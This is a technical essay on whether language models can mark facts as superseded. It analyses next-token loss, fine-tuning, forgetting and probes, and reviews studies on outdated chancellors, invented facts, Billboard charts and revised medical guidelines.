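# Whether language models can mark a fact as superseded, and how they store familiarity, truth and recency

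## What next-token training stores, and what marking a fact as superseded would require

A language model takes the start of a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the tokens that came next in a large collection of text get a high probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind, and people increasingly use them to look things up. This is less reliable for facts that change, because text written before a change stays in circulation. Training text from the web therefore contains both the old answer and the new one, and often more copies of the old one.

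The German chancellorship is a convenient example. Angela Merkel held the office until December 2021, when Olaf Scholz succeeded her, and the Bundestag elected Friedrich Merz to succeed Scholz on 6 May 2025 (*Friedrich Merz is German Chancellor*, 2025). A model trained on text about all three may name Scholz as the present chancellor. It may instead name Merz, but also agree when a user asks whether Scholz is the chancellor. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models behaved this way with invented facts. Or the model may correctly name Merz and treat Scholz as a former chancellor. The question is whether ordinary training can produce this last result, or whether it only makes some names more probable than others.

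### Out of date and never true

In October 2026, "Olaf Scholz is the chancellor of Germany" and "Markus Söder is the chancellor of Germany" are both untrue. But the first used to be true, while Söder, the premier of Bavaria, has never been chancellor. A model that lumps the two sentences together has lost that distinction.

The difference becomes exact once a fact is a function of time. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, take a fact φ to be an entity together with a relation (Germany, head of government) and let the correct answer stay constant over a series of intervals that do not overlap, one for each holder:

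a(φ, t) = hᵢ whenever startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ

For Germany, the function returns Merkel for any date from November 2005 to December 2021, then Scholz until May 2025, then Merz. A statement that h holds the office is superseded at time t if a(φ, s) = h at some earlier time s but a(φ, t) is someone else. It was never true if a(φ, s) differs from h at every s up to t.

A superseded statement can become true again. "Donald Trump is the president of the United States" became true in January 2017, went out of date in January 2021 and became true again in January 2025. A model that permanently labeled a statement "old" when it was first superseded would therefore get some cases wrong. Only undated present-tense statements expire, but they make up a great deal of writing. A dated statement such as "Scholz was chancellor in 2023" will be as true in 2050 as it is today.

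A model's training cutoff is the latest date represented in its training data. Elbadry and colleagues say a fact has drifted for a model if the correct answer at the model's cutoff differs from the correct answer now. A model with a 2024 cutoff that names Scholz as chancellor in 2026 gives an answer that was right when its data was collected. They call this stale recall and distinguish it from confabulation, where the model produces a name that appears nowhere in the list of holders. The 2024 model's training data contains no sentences describing Merz as chancellor, so at best it could guess, from how long chancellors usually last, that its answer may have expired. A model trained on text from both periods has the information to do better than guess.

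### The loss, and what minimises it

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model predicts, and for nearly all language models this number is the cross-entropy loss. Call the text so far the context s. Write f(w | s) for the share of cases in which token w follows s in the training text, and q(w | s) for the probability that the model gives to w. The loss, which Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, write out in equivalent notation, is the average over contexts of

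− Σ f(w | s) log q(w | s)

with the sum running over all tokens w. For each context this quantity splits into two parts:

− Σ f log q = H(f) + KL(f ‖ q)

H(f) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor, and it does not depend on the model. KL(f ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ f log(f / q). It measures the mismatch between the model and the text, and is zero when q = f and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, for every context that occurs there. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves this for a finite text, showing that if context j occurs Nⱼ times and token k follows it Nⱼₖ times, the best probability for k after j is Nⱼₖ / Nⱼ. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) gives the same decomposition, with the entropy as the lower bound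 on the training loss.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The chancellor of Germany is", of which 900 end in "Scholz" and 100 in "Merz". (This leaves out Merkel and treats each surname as one token.) If a model gives "Merz" probability x and "Scholz" 1 − x, its average loss is −0.9 log(1 − x) − 0.1 log x. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is when 0.9 / (1 − x) = 0.1 / x. The best x is therefore 0.1, the share of the sentences that end in "Merz". With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.325. A model that gave "Merz", the current chancellor, a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 2.08, more than six times as high, so favouring the right answer makes the model worse at predicting this text.

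A date in the prompt can change which name is the best prediction, even though the training text and the loss stay the same. Suppose 100 of the same 1,000 sentences carry the date 2026, and that 90 of these name Merz while 10, perhaps copied from older pages, name Scholz. The other 900 carry earlier dates, and 10 of them name Merz. When the date is in the context, the counting rule applies to each date separately. The best probability for "Merz" is 90 / 100 = 0.9 after "2026" and 10 / 900, or about 0.011, after the earlier dates. Without a date, the best probability is the weighted average of the two, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011, or about 0.1.

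The date is also worth having. With it, the average loss over the 1,000 sentences falls from 0.325 to 0.087.

Real models only come near this optimum. The obstacles Saunshi and colleagues list are imperfect optimisation, limited data, and the limited range of functions the network can express. Chatbots also undergo later training on human ratings, which moves their answers away from raw frequencies.

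A more important limitation here is that the counting rule treats each context separately. "Is Scholz the chancellor of Germany?" is a different context from "The chancellor of Germany is", and the best probability of "yes" after it is the share of times "yes" followed that question in the training text. The 1,000 sentences do not determine that share. If the question never occurs in the text, the loss does not constrain the answer, which then depends entirely on how the network generalises from other sentences. The mathematics therefore does not require a model that has switched from "Scholz" to "Merz" in one context to switch in the other.

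### Training on the new version last

The explanation so far has assumed that all the training sentences count together. But developers who want to update a model rarely retrain it from the beginning. Instead, they fine-tune it, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of text. Doing this in several stages, each with its own data, is called sequential fine-tuning, and training then no longer averages over all the sentences together.

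The sum shows why. If the fine-tuning set consists of the 100 Merz sentences, the 900 Scholz sentences are no longer counted, so the best probability for "Merz" is 100 / 100 = 1. Let x be the probability of "Merz" and z the corresponding log-odds of "Merz" against "Scholz". On the full text, the slope of the loss with respect to z is x − 0.1, which is negative when x is below 0.1 and positive when it is above, so gradual adjustment settles at 0.1. On the fine-tuning set, the slope is x − 1, which is negative for every x below 1, so each step makes "Merz" more probable until the developers stop. The final probability depends on the number of steps and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

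Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a very small model (2 million weights) on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They then repeated the run with replay, and the forgetting disappeared. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, used the copy to generate examples of the tasks already learned, and trained the original on these together with the new material. The total loss was L(new) + λ L(replay), where λ sets the weight of the replayed examples. In a more realistic test, they trained a model of 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replay again removed most of the damage.

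Larger models forget as well. *Forget About It* (2025) reports fine-tuning models of 3 and 11 billion weights on a sequence of language tasks. After 2,000 steps, their loss on the first task was of the same order of magnitude as that of a model trained on all the other tasks but never on that one, although "the same order of magnitude" is a loose standard.

Besides replay, a model's spare capacity and learning rate also affect forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that a small model trained on a very large amount of text has little room left for new material and must overwrite something to learn it. They also found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires many more training steps.

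Replay, the usual remedy for forgetting, tends to undo the update when a fact has been replaced, unless something in the context, such as a date, keeps the two versions apart. A model with enough capacity can keep both addition and sorting because they do not contradict each other. But the Scholz and Merz sentences give different continuations of the same context. By the counting rule, replaying the old sentences in their original proportion would move the probability of "Merz" back towards 0.1. This conclusion follows from the loss and is not an experimental finding.

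Many experimenters also save money by leaving most of the model unchanged. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and thin matrices of width 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In the mathematics test of Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, although one would expect such a small change to disturb old knowledge less. This is a single comparison on one small model, but it is reason enough not to assume that LoRA and full fine-tuning affect an old fact in the same way.

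### What the loss leaves out, and why that settles less than it seems to

The loss depends on contexts, tokens and frequencies, with no variable for whether or when a sentence was true. Information about time enters only as text, when someone has written down a date. If Merz had lost the second ballot too, but every newspaper and website had still printed the same words, the training text would be identical, and so would the loss and the best possible model.

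Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model stitches together sequences of words without any model of the world, and called it a stochastic parrot. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood because it only predicts sequences.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. An investor may care only about profit and still have beliefs about the companies she invests in, and she will probably do badly if those beliefs are inaccurate. Similarly, separating true from false statements may be a good way to predict the next token, in which case training could produce a network that does it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes a comparison with evolution, which selects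 for reproduction but has produced animals that track the truth in some domains. Neither paper claims that language models have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that some environments create little or no pressure towards accurate beliefs, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

The reply is correct, and in the chancellor example it applies when a model can work out the date of a passage. Doing so can reduce its loss from 0.325 to 0.087, provided it has stored who held the office when. A passage can reveal its date indirectly, by mentioning an event from a known year or by referring to "former chancellor Olaf Scholz", a phrase that is hard to predict without some record that his term has ended. Such clues are common in ordinary web text, so a model trained on enough of it can lower its loss by encoding time.

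Truth is a less clear case. Knowing what writers of a given kind of text assert helps a model predict that text, but what they assert only partly overlaps with the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein list some properties that would coincide with truth on most test questions: being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by scientists. With superseded facts, two more properties can be mistaken for truth, being the answer printed most often and being the answer that appeared last in the model's training.

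By contrast, when a model is fine-tuned on 100 undated sentences about Chancellor Merz, marking Scholz as a former chancellor does not lower the loss. One model may now treat Scholz as Merz's predecessor, another may still accept him as chancellor, and a third may have lost the information about him, yet all three can predict the 100 sentences equally well. The original training may have taught the network that a country has one chancellor at a time, and the new sentences may activate that pattern, but the fine-tuning loss does nothing to ensure it. So a model's failure to retire the old answer after such an update is good evidence about the update, but much weaker evidence about what next-token training can store in general.

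### Familiarity, truth value, recency and training-order recency

An experimenter who wants to find out what a model has stored has to separate several quantities that are usually correlated. The table lists the four that matter, with their values for the sentence "Scholz is the chancellor of Germany" and an imagined model. The model learned from text up to 2026, and its developers then fine-tuned it on a newspaper archive from 2023.

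| Quantity | Definition | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | How far training has raised the probability that the model gives to a statement, true or not | High, since the archive has just raised it further |
| Truth value | Whether the statement is true at a stated time | True for 2023, false for October 2026 |
| Recency | How late in the world's calendar the fact holds | Until May 2025, so earlier than Merz |
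| Training-order recency | How late in training the model last met the information | Later than anything about Merz |

Familiarity is the only one of the four that the loss acts on directly. One way to measure it is to subtract a sentence's log-probability before training from its log-probability after training.

Recency and training-order recency are the pair most easily confused. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so training order has little to do with the calendar, and a page from 2009 may come after one from 2024. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) separated the two by fine-tuning a model with about a billion weights on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. Random strings of letters replaced the names so that the model couldn't draw on what it had already learned about each person. The order of the sets had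 nothing to do with when the people lived, so any trace of that order inside the model comes from training.

An ordinary updating experiment trains a model on the old answer, then on the new one, and asks for the answer. Unlike in the imagined newspaper archive, the new answer is then true, later in the calendar and the one the model was trained on last, and fine-tuning has just made it more familiar. If the model answers "Merz", any of these four properties could explain it. Telling them apart requires deliberately separating them, by training on the old answer last, training on the false answer more often, or giving a date in the prompt for which the less familiar answer is correct.

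### Five tests

What, then, would count as representing that a fact is out of date? Herrmann and Levinstein give a usable definition for truth. An internal representation of truth is a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses that tag, along with other information, to work out its output. Supersession needs a richer tag, one that separates current statements from expired ones and both from statements that were never true. Five tests bear on whether a model has it, three of them on its answers and two on its interior:

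1. Generating the new answer. Asked who the chancellor is, the model names Merz.
2. Rejecting the old answer. Asked whether Scholz is the chancellor, it answers no.
3. Recalling the old answer for its period. Asked who was chancellor in 2023, it names Scholz.
4. Carrying an internal signal. Something in the model's activations, the numbers that it computes while processing a sentence, distinguishes an expired statement from a current one and from one that was never true.
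5. Using that signal. When researchers alter the signal, the model's answers change in the way that the meaning of the signal predicts.

Naming Merz proves little, for the reasons just given. Rejecting Scholz is a matter of verification, the judging of a proposed answer, as opposed to generation, the producing of one, and how hard it is depends on which wrong answer the experimenter proposes. Davidson and colleagues score verification as

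(1 − α) P(yes | right answer) + α P(no | wrong answer)

where α is the share of questions that propose a wrong answer. With α at one half, a model that agrees to everything scores 0.5, so they subtract 0.5 and leave it with nothing. They also remark that the choice of wrong answer matters: a model will turn down "Banana" as the capital of France far more readily than it will turn down "London". The same goes for chancellors. A model that accepts Merz, rejects Söder and still accepts Scholz gets full marks when Söder is the wrong answer, and does no better than the model that always agrees when Scholz is. The expired answer has to be among the candidates.

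Asking the model to recall Scholz for 2023 tests whether it has kept the old fact and marked it as expired, or has simply erased it. A model that had lost Scholz would still name Merz and might well reject Scholz, so it would look up to date without the 2023 question. Even a model that gets all three kinds of question right could be relying on separate memorized sentences, one containing "2023" and another "2026", with no general mark for outdated facts. Because correct answers can't rule this out, we also need to look inside the model.

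The usual instrument for looking is a probe. Researchers run many statements through the model, record the activations h at a chosen layer and token, and fit a simple classifier to them, typically

probability = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the offset b to match labels that the researchers supply. The language model itself does not change. If the probe works on statements it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about the label. The split between fitting and testing has to run between facts, since otherwise the probe may just memorise which names belong to which label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted theirs on 80% of the people in each training stage and tested them on the remaining 20%.

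Even that may not be enough. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier team's probes for truth and found that, at the last layer of a large model, the probes correctly classified 83% of statements about science. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and negated statements about companies to the fitting data raised it only to 53%. The probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original statements but was not truth itself. Later researchers have looked for directions in activation space that separate true from false statements more robustly, but even a clean separation would not be enough to identify a superseded fact, because it would put Scholz and Söder in the same class. A probe for familiarity, on the other hand, might well put Scholz with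 Merz, so the informative comparison includes all three names.

A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle who buys shares based on his own bad stock market forecasts, even though a listener could extract good forecasts from his advice. It would be odd to call the good forecasts his beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann take the underlying requirement from Harding, who holds that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern can be wrong.

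Researchers can change a model's activations directly, for example by adding a multiple of the probe's direction w, and see how the output changes. If the direction stands for "expired", adding it to the activations for a sentence about Merz should make the model more inclined to deny that Merz is chancellor now, without changing its answer about 2023. If neither answer changes, either the model was not using the signal or the change was too small or made in the wrong layer. If the answer about 2023 changes as well, the direction probably stands for something broader, such as whether the model accepts a statement at all.

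## Replacing an invented fact with a new one

Davidson and colleagues tested updating with invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. No web page mentions the disease, so a model can learn about its cure only from sentences the experimenters chose, in an order they also chose. With real chancellors, hardly anyone outside the company that trained the model could say how often each name appeared in its training data, or when.

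### Training on one answer, then on another

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 150 invented facts, 25 each on politics, religion, science, medicine, society and societal bias. Each fact links two names by a relation. In Davidson and colleagues' example, a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact had ten paraphrases, which gave 1,500 training sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed overlaps so that no invented name appeared in two unrelated facts.

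They taught these facts to eight models already trained to follow instructions. The models came from four families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3), each at two sizes, 3 to 4 billion weights and 11 to 14 billion. They used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, so the doubts about LoRA do not apply.

After a model had learned the original facts, the experimenters continued its training in one of two ways. For the update, they trained it only on sentences with a new answer, for example that a different invented drug cures Axzazari. To test forgetting, they instead trained it on about 1,000 factual sentences from Wikipedia that were unrelated to the invented facts. They halved the learning rate for the update because a lower rate kept the models' answers to other questions intact. The best rate varied a good deal between models. The update used a rate of 3.5 millionths for both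 Qwen models and 1 millionth for the larger Llama.

The tests consisted of an open question ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and two verification questions. One asked whether a proposed answer was correct and the other whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "True" would get one of them wrong. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For the main results, a simple program searched for the right name in the open answers and read off "True" or "False" in the others. Davidson and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers as a check, and the two methods agreed closely.

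The training format may have affected the result. Chat models learn from conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns. The experimenters put every training sentence in the user's turn and left the assistant's turn unused. They chose this format after two others had worked badly, one of which damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. The models were therefore trained to predict what a user might claim about Axzazari, but tested on judging such a claim as the assistant.

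### Accepting both answers

After the update, the models gave the new answer to the open question. But when the experimenters proposed the old answer, the models could still accept it as correct, and they accepted the new one too. This multi-verse state recurred across the model families. It persisted even when the models were told to reason first, which gave them a chance to recall the new answer and notice that it differed from the proposed one.

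At every stage, Davidson and colleagues also asked control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, and accuracy on these barely changed during the update in any of the eight models. So the cause does not seem to be a general tendency to agree with any sentence that contains a newly learned name. However, these controls change the disease and keep the drug. A control equivalent to asking about Söder would keep the disease and propose a drug that no training sentence had connected with it.

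A more serious difficulty is that accepting both answers may not be a mistake. A disease can have two cures, so a model trained first on text saying that Hoibalbali cures Axzazari, and then on text saying that another drug does, is arguably right to accept both. A chancellor is different because a country has only one at a time. How much of the multi-verse state counts as an error therefore depends on how many of the invented relations allow only one answer.

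Davidson and colleagues' explanation is that nothing in the update text invalidates the old fact. This fits the earlier analysis of the loss, but it does not explain why the models stop *giving* the old answer, since the text contains no instruction to do that either.

### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

In the same experiments, models learning the original facts could verify an answer before they could produce it. This held in nearly every category for nearly every model, so it does not come from averaging a few easy topics with many hard ones. With enough training, the models became as good at producing answers as at verifying them. Yuda Song and colleagues had earlier found no gap between the two abilities on a benchmark of ordinary factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models in that study had been trained on the facts often enough for the gap to close.

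Verification also held up better than generation under unrelated training. As the models trained on the Wikipedia sentences, their loss on the original 1,500 sentences rose, and their ability to produce the answers fell correspondingly. Verification declined much less and levelled off while the loss kept rising, so it was still useful after generation had collapsed. Psychologists have observed a similar difference in people, who often recognise a name they cannot recall.

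This complicates the idea that a model accepts whatever is familiar, because verification stayed high while the original sentences became less probable. If familiarity explains the verdicts, the relevant measure cannot be the sentence's absolute probability. It could still be the answer's probability relative to other possible answers, which may remain high after the full sentence has become less likely.

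### A toy model of the asymmetry

A small calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, shows how a model might stop giving an answer but still accept it.

Before a language model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score for each candidate, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose that, after the update, only three names compete to complete "The cure for Axzazari is", each of them a single token.

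| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Slope of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New answer | 12 | 0.99908 | −0.00092 |
| Old answer | 5 | 0.00091 | 0.00091 |
| Unrelated name | 0 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |

A model with these logits gives the old answer a probability of about 0.001, so it almost never produces that answer. The old answer is still exp(5) ≈ 148 times as likely as the unrelated name.

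The last column shows why more training does little about this. As in the chancellor example, the slope for the answer named in the training text is its probability minus 1, and the slope for every other candidate is that candidate's probability. Training moves each logit against its slope, so it lowers the old answer's logit in proportion to the old answer's probability. The old answer's slope was about 0.5 when the old and new answers were tied. It is now below 0.001 and keeps shrinking as the old answer becomes less likely.

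The slowdown is severe. If training could adjust the three logits directly, with a step size of 1, it would take about 550 steps to go from the tie to the values in the table, and about 85,000 more to lower the old answer's logit from 5 to 2.5. The old answer would still be 13 times as likely as the unrelated name. Anyone watching the loss would have stopped training long before then.

Explaining the multi-verse state requires one more assumption, about how the model verifies facts. Davidson and colleagues point out that older work on databases of facts distinguished two tasks. Finding the missing half of a fact is a relative task, since the right candidate only has to score higher than the others. Judging a complete fact is an absolute task, since its score has to exceed a threshold. Suppose the toy model generates the candidate with the highest logit and, when verifying, accepts any candidate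 with a logit above 3. It then generates only the new answer, but accepts both the new and old answers and rejects the unrelated name.

The same assumption accounts for the other two findings. Early in training, the right answer may have a logit of 5 while a thousand other names have a logit of 0. The right answer is over the threshold, but a model that samples names in proportion to their probabilities will produce it only 13% of the time. During unrelated training, the right answer's logit may fall from 12 to 5 while that of some common drug name rises to 6. The model now gives the wrong drug, although it would still accept the right one.

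A single toy model accounts for three findings, which is encouraging but does not prove the mechanism. In a real network the logits share weights, so a training step that makes the new drug more likely can also raise or lower the old drug's logit. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a real threshold would have to be relative to the logit of some typical name. The model's prediction of "True" after a proposed answer is also made in a different context from the open question, and need not depend on the open question's logits at all.

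The toy predicts that models will keep accepting old answers whose probability has stayed well above that of unrelated names, and will reject the rest. Researchers could check this fact by fact. The toy also assumes that an old answer can keep its raised probability after the model can no longer give it when asked. Experiments that write many facts into a model in sequence, such as *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), are also relevant to that assumption.

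### How far the invented facts resemble real ones

The training sentences were short, and each stated its fact outright. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary text is messier and less dense. They conjecture that their setup therefore gives a lower bound on the effects they report.

That seems plausible when a model learns a fact for the first time. It is less clear when the model replaces one, because messy text often contains what the clean sentences left out, such as a mention of the "former chancellor". Such phrases count directly against the old answer, so the clean sentences may have made the multi-verse state more common than it would be after an update with real news. Dated training text can also supply the missing information.

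The models were also trained on the invented facts after pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of general text. Davidson and colleagues consider this representative of "mid-training", an increasingly common stage in which developers train a pretrained model on a further selection of text. They leave open what would happen during pretraining. The old and new versions of a fact would normally be mixed together there, so neither would have the advantage of coming last.

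Davidson and colleagues think the gap between verification and generation is not a fundamental limit of transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. They attribute it to how developers select data and train models, and as support they note that the gap closes with enough exposure and that large commercial models do well on widely reported facts. This is good evidence about facts with a single version, but weaker evidence about superseded facts, because a model may learn to produce and verify the new answer perfectly without learning to reject the old one. The multi-verse state does not count against their view either, because the update text gave the models no reason to reject the old answer.

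### Commercial models and facts from the real world

Davidson and colleagues also questioned OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families. They could not control these models' training, so they chose records that should differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. They made the false statements by altering the true numbers, for instance by moving an index value by up to 2%.

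The table shows the averages over the three kinds of record. The last column shows the results for false statements when the models' reasoning effort was raised from low to medium.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | False statements rejected, more reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
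| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Every model was better at verifying than at generating. But all except Gemini 3.1 Pro were also better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones, which indicates a bias towards agreement. More reasoning strengthened this bias in the GPT models. A model with this bias will accept many outdated answers even if it has stored nothing special about them, so a test of superseded facts has to correct for the bias.

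The transcripts are another reason for caution. None of the models refused a verification question, although several often declined to answer the open ones. When asked to verify lottery numbers from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted them in one case because it reasoned that statements in prompts like this usually match the official record. In another case, it decided that such specific numbers were probably made up to test for hallucination. These verdicts came from guesses about the questioner and had little to do with stored facts about the lottery.

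In one worked example, Alice and Bob bring the same model different scores for a 2013 NBA game, and Alice is right. On games from that period, GPT 5.4 produces the right score half the time, accepts a correct score 80% of the time and rejects an incorrect one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues calculate that it will back Alice alone in 70% of cases and endorse both people in about 10%. These figures are products (0.80 × 0.88 and 0.80 × 0.12), so they assume that the two verdicts are independent. If the model tends to accept whatever score it is given for some games and reject it for others, it will endorse both people more often.

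### Last week's number three

To study facts that really do replace one another, Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American ranking of popular songs. They asked whether a given song held a given rank in a given week. Some false versions named a random other song from the top ten, and others named the song that held the same rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later. The random songs control for the bias towards agreement, because that bias alone should make a model accept both kinds of false statement equally often.

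The models rejected songs from neighbouring weeks significantly less often than random ones. The difference was largest at one week's distance and small at five. Davidson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 14,950 answers from each of two models, controlling for the year of the chart because the models knew recent charts better. The coefficient for songs with the same rank in another week was −0.54 for GPT 5.4 and −0.47 for Gemini 3 Flash (standard error 0.04 for each), which means the odds of rejection were 42% and 37% lower, respectively. For example, if GPT 5.4 rejected 80% of random songs, it would reject about 70% of those from another week.

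Davidson and colleagues call this a residual multi-verse pattern. The effect is well established, but the name only partly fits. A song that reached number three the week after the one in question was not a superseded answer, because it had not yet held the rank. Gemini 3 Flash confused the right week with later weeks about as readily as with earlier ones. This looks like blurred dates, which can occur even if the model retains no superseded answers. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with earlier weeks, with a coefficient of −0.37 for the week before and −0.16 for the week after, which is closer to what one would expect from superseded facts.

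All the questions also included a date, so they tested whether a model can match an answer to the right week, which is like recalling Scholz for 2023, and not whether it can name the song at number three now. A song that spent a week at number three will also appear in more sentences with "number three" than a random hit does, so familiarity alone could produce some of the effect.

### Revised medical advice

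Superseded statements carry higher stakes in medicine, where a doctor may act on a recommendation that a newer guideline has withdrawn. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between earlier and later versions of clinical guidelines. They sorted these into 12 types, such as additions, replacements and changes in how strongly a guideline recommends something. For Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, outdated content persisted in 10.7% of answers about changes in strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% for additions.

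To get these figures, Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, and asked it to revise the recommendation in light of that evidence. Old content in the answer may therefore have come straight from the prompt. The figures measure how well the model edits a text in its prompt. They provide almost no evidence about what its weights have stored, so they don't show the multi-verse state in a hospital setting. The researchers also ran the model without any guideline text, but they did not base the retention figures on those answers.

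The comparison is also weaker evidence than it appears. An addition is a recommendation with no counterpart in the earlier guideline, so an answer has little old advice to retain. The counts are small too. The percentages work out to 16 answers for the 149 changes in strength or certainty and 16 for the 541 additions. However, the difference remained after statistical adjustment for the length of the texts, their similarity and the years between the two versions.

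GPT-5 extracted the changes from the guidelines and later classified which answers retained outdated content. Two physicians reviewed 300 of the answers and mostly agreed with GPT-5's grades on whether an answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and incorporated the change in full. They did not assess whether answers retained outdated content.

The study does show that models' answers often reflect a revision without fully incorporating it. Qwen3-4B's answers reflected the change in 90.8% of cases and incorporated it fully in 58.5%. For replacements, the type of revision closest to a change of chancellor, the figures were 94.5% and 41.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, reached 98.0% and 77.9% across all types. An instruction to put the new evidence first lowered Qwen3-4B's overall rate of outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but had no detectable effect on full incorporation.

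An earlier medical study comes closer to testing what models store in their weights. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 4,290 patient scenarios around recommendations on diabetes and infectious diseases. Their baseline test gave seven models no guideline text to consult. GPT-4o endorsed current advice 90% of the time but rejected outdated advice only 39.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed current advice 92% of the time and rejected outdated advice 27.8% of the time.

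This resembles the multi-verse state, in that the model accepts both the new version and the old one. However, Wu and colleagues wrote the "outdated" versions themselves by changing current recommendations so that the two versions contradicted each other. Some of these may never have been anyone's medical advice, in which case they were never true rather than superseded. A model could accept them because they sound like real guidelines, or because it tends to agree.

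The rates for Ministral-8B suggest that this tendency matters a great deal. It rejected outdated advice at a rate of 0.80, the highest of any model, but its overall score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 0.60. If its overall score is the average of its two rates, as the scores reported for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B appear to be, it endorsed current advice at a rate of no more than about 0.40.

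## Writing twenty facts into a model one after another

The toy model of the multi-verse state assumes that an old answer can keep a raised probability after a language model has stopped giving it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this. They wrote twenty invented facts into a model one at a time. After the last one, they examined the model's answers about the earlier facts and the probability it gave to the sentences stating them.

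### Repeated statements and varied examples

The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. Most of the facts contradicted ordinary knowledge, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the researchers trained a new LoRA update and merged it into the weights before training the next, so each update started from a model that all the earlier ones had changed.

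They compared two kinds of training text. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples: paraphrases, questions with answers, scenarios in which the fact has a consequence, and contrasts between the fact and the belief it contradicts.

The test questions were new to the model, and some required it to use the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading requires the conclusion that it would melt, while lenient grading also accepts an answer that only repeats the fact. When the model was trained on repeated statements, lenient scores immediately after one write were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Repetition had taught the model to recite the fact more than to use it, and eight times as many training steps did not fix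 this.

After all twenty writes, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts under strict grading, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%, respectively.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether training on varied examples stores a fact more firmly. They wrote an original fact into a model, followed by the same ten later facts, and chose the training text separately for the original and for the later ones. They used 24 original facts, with three runs each. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact at the end.

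| Training text for the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

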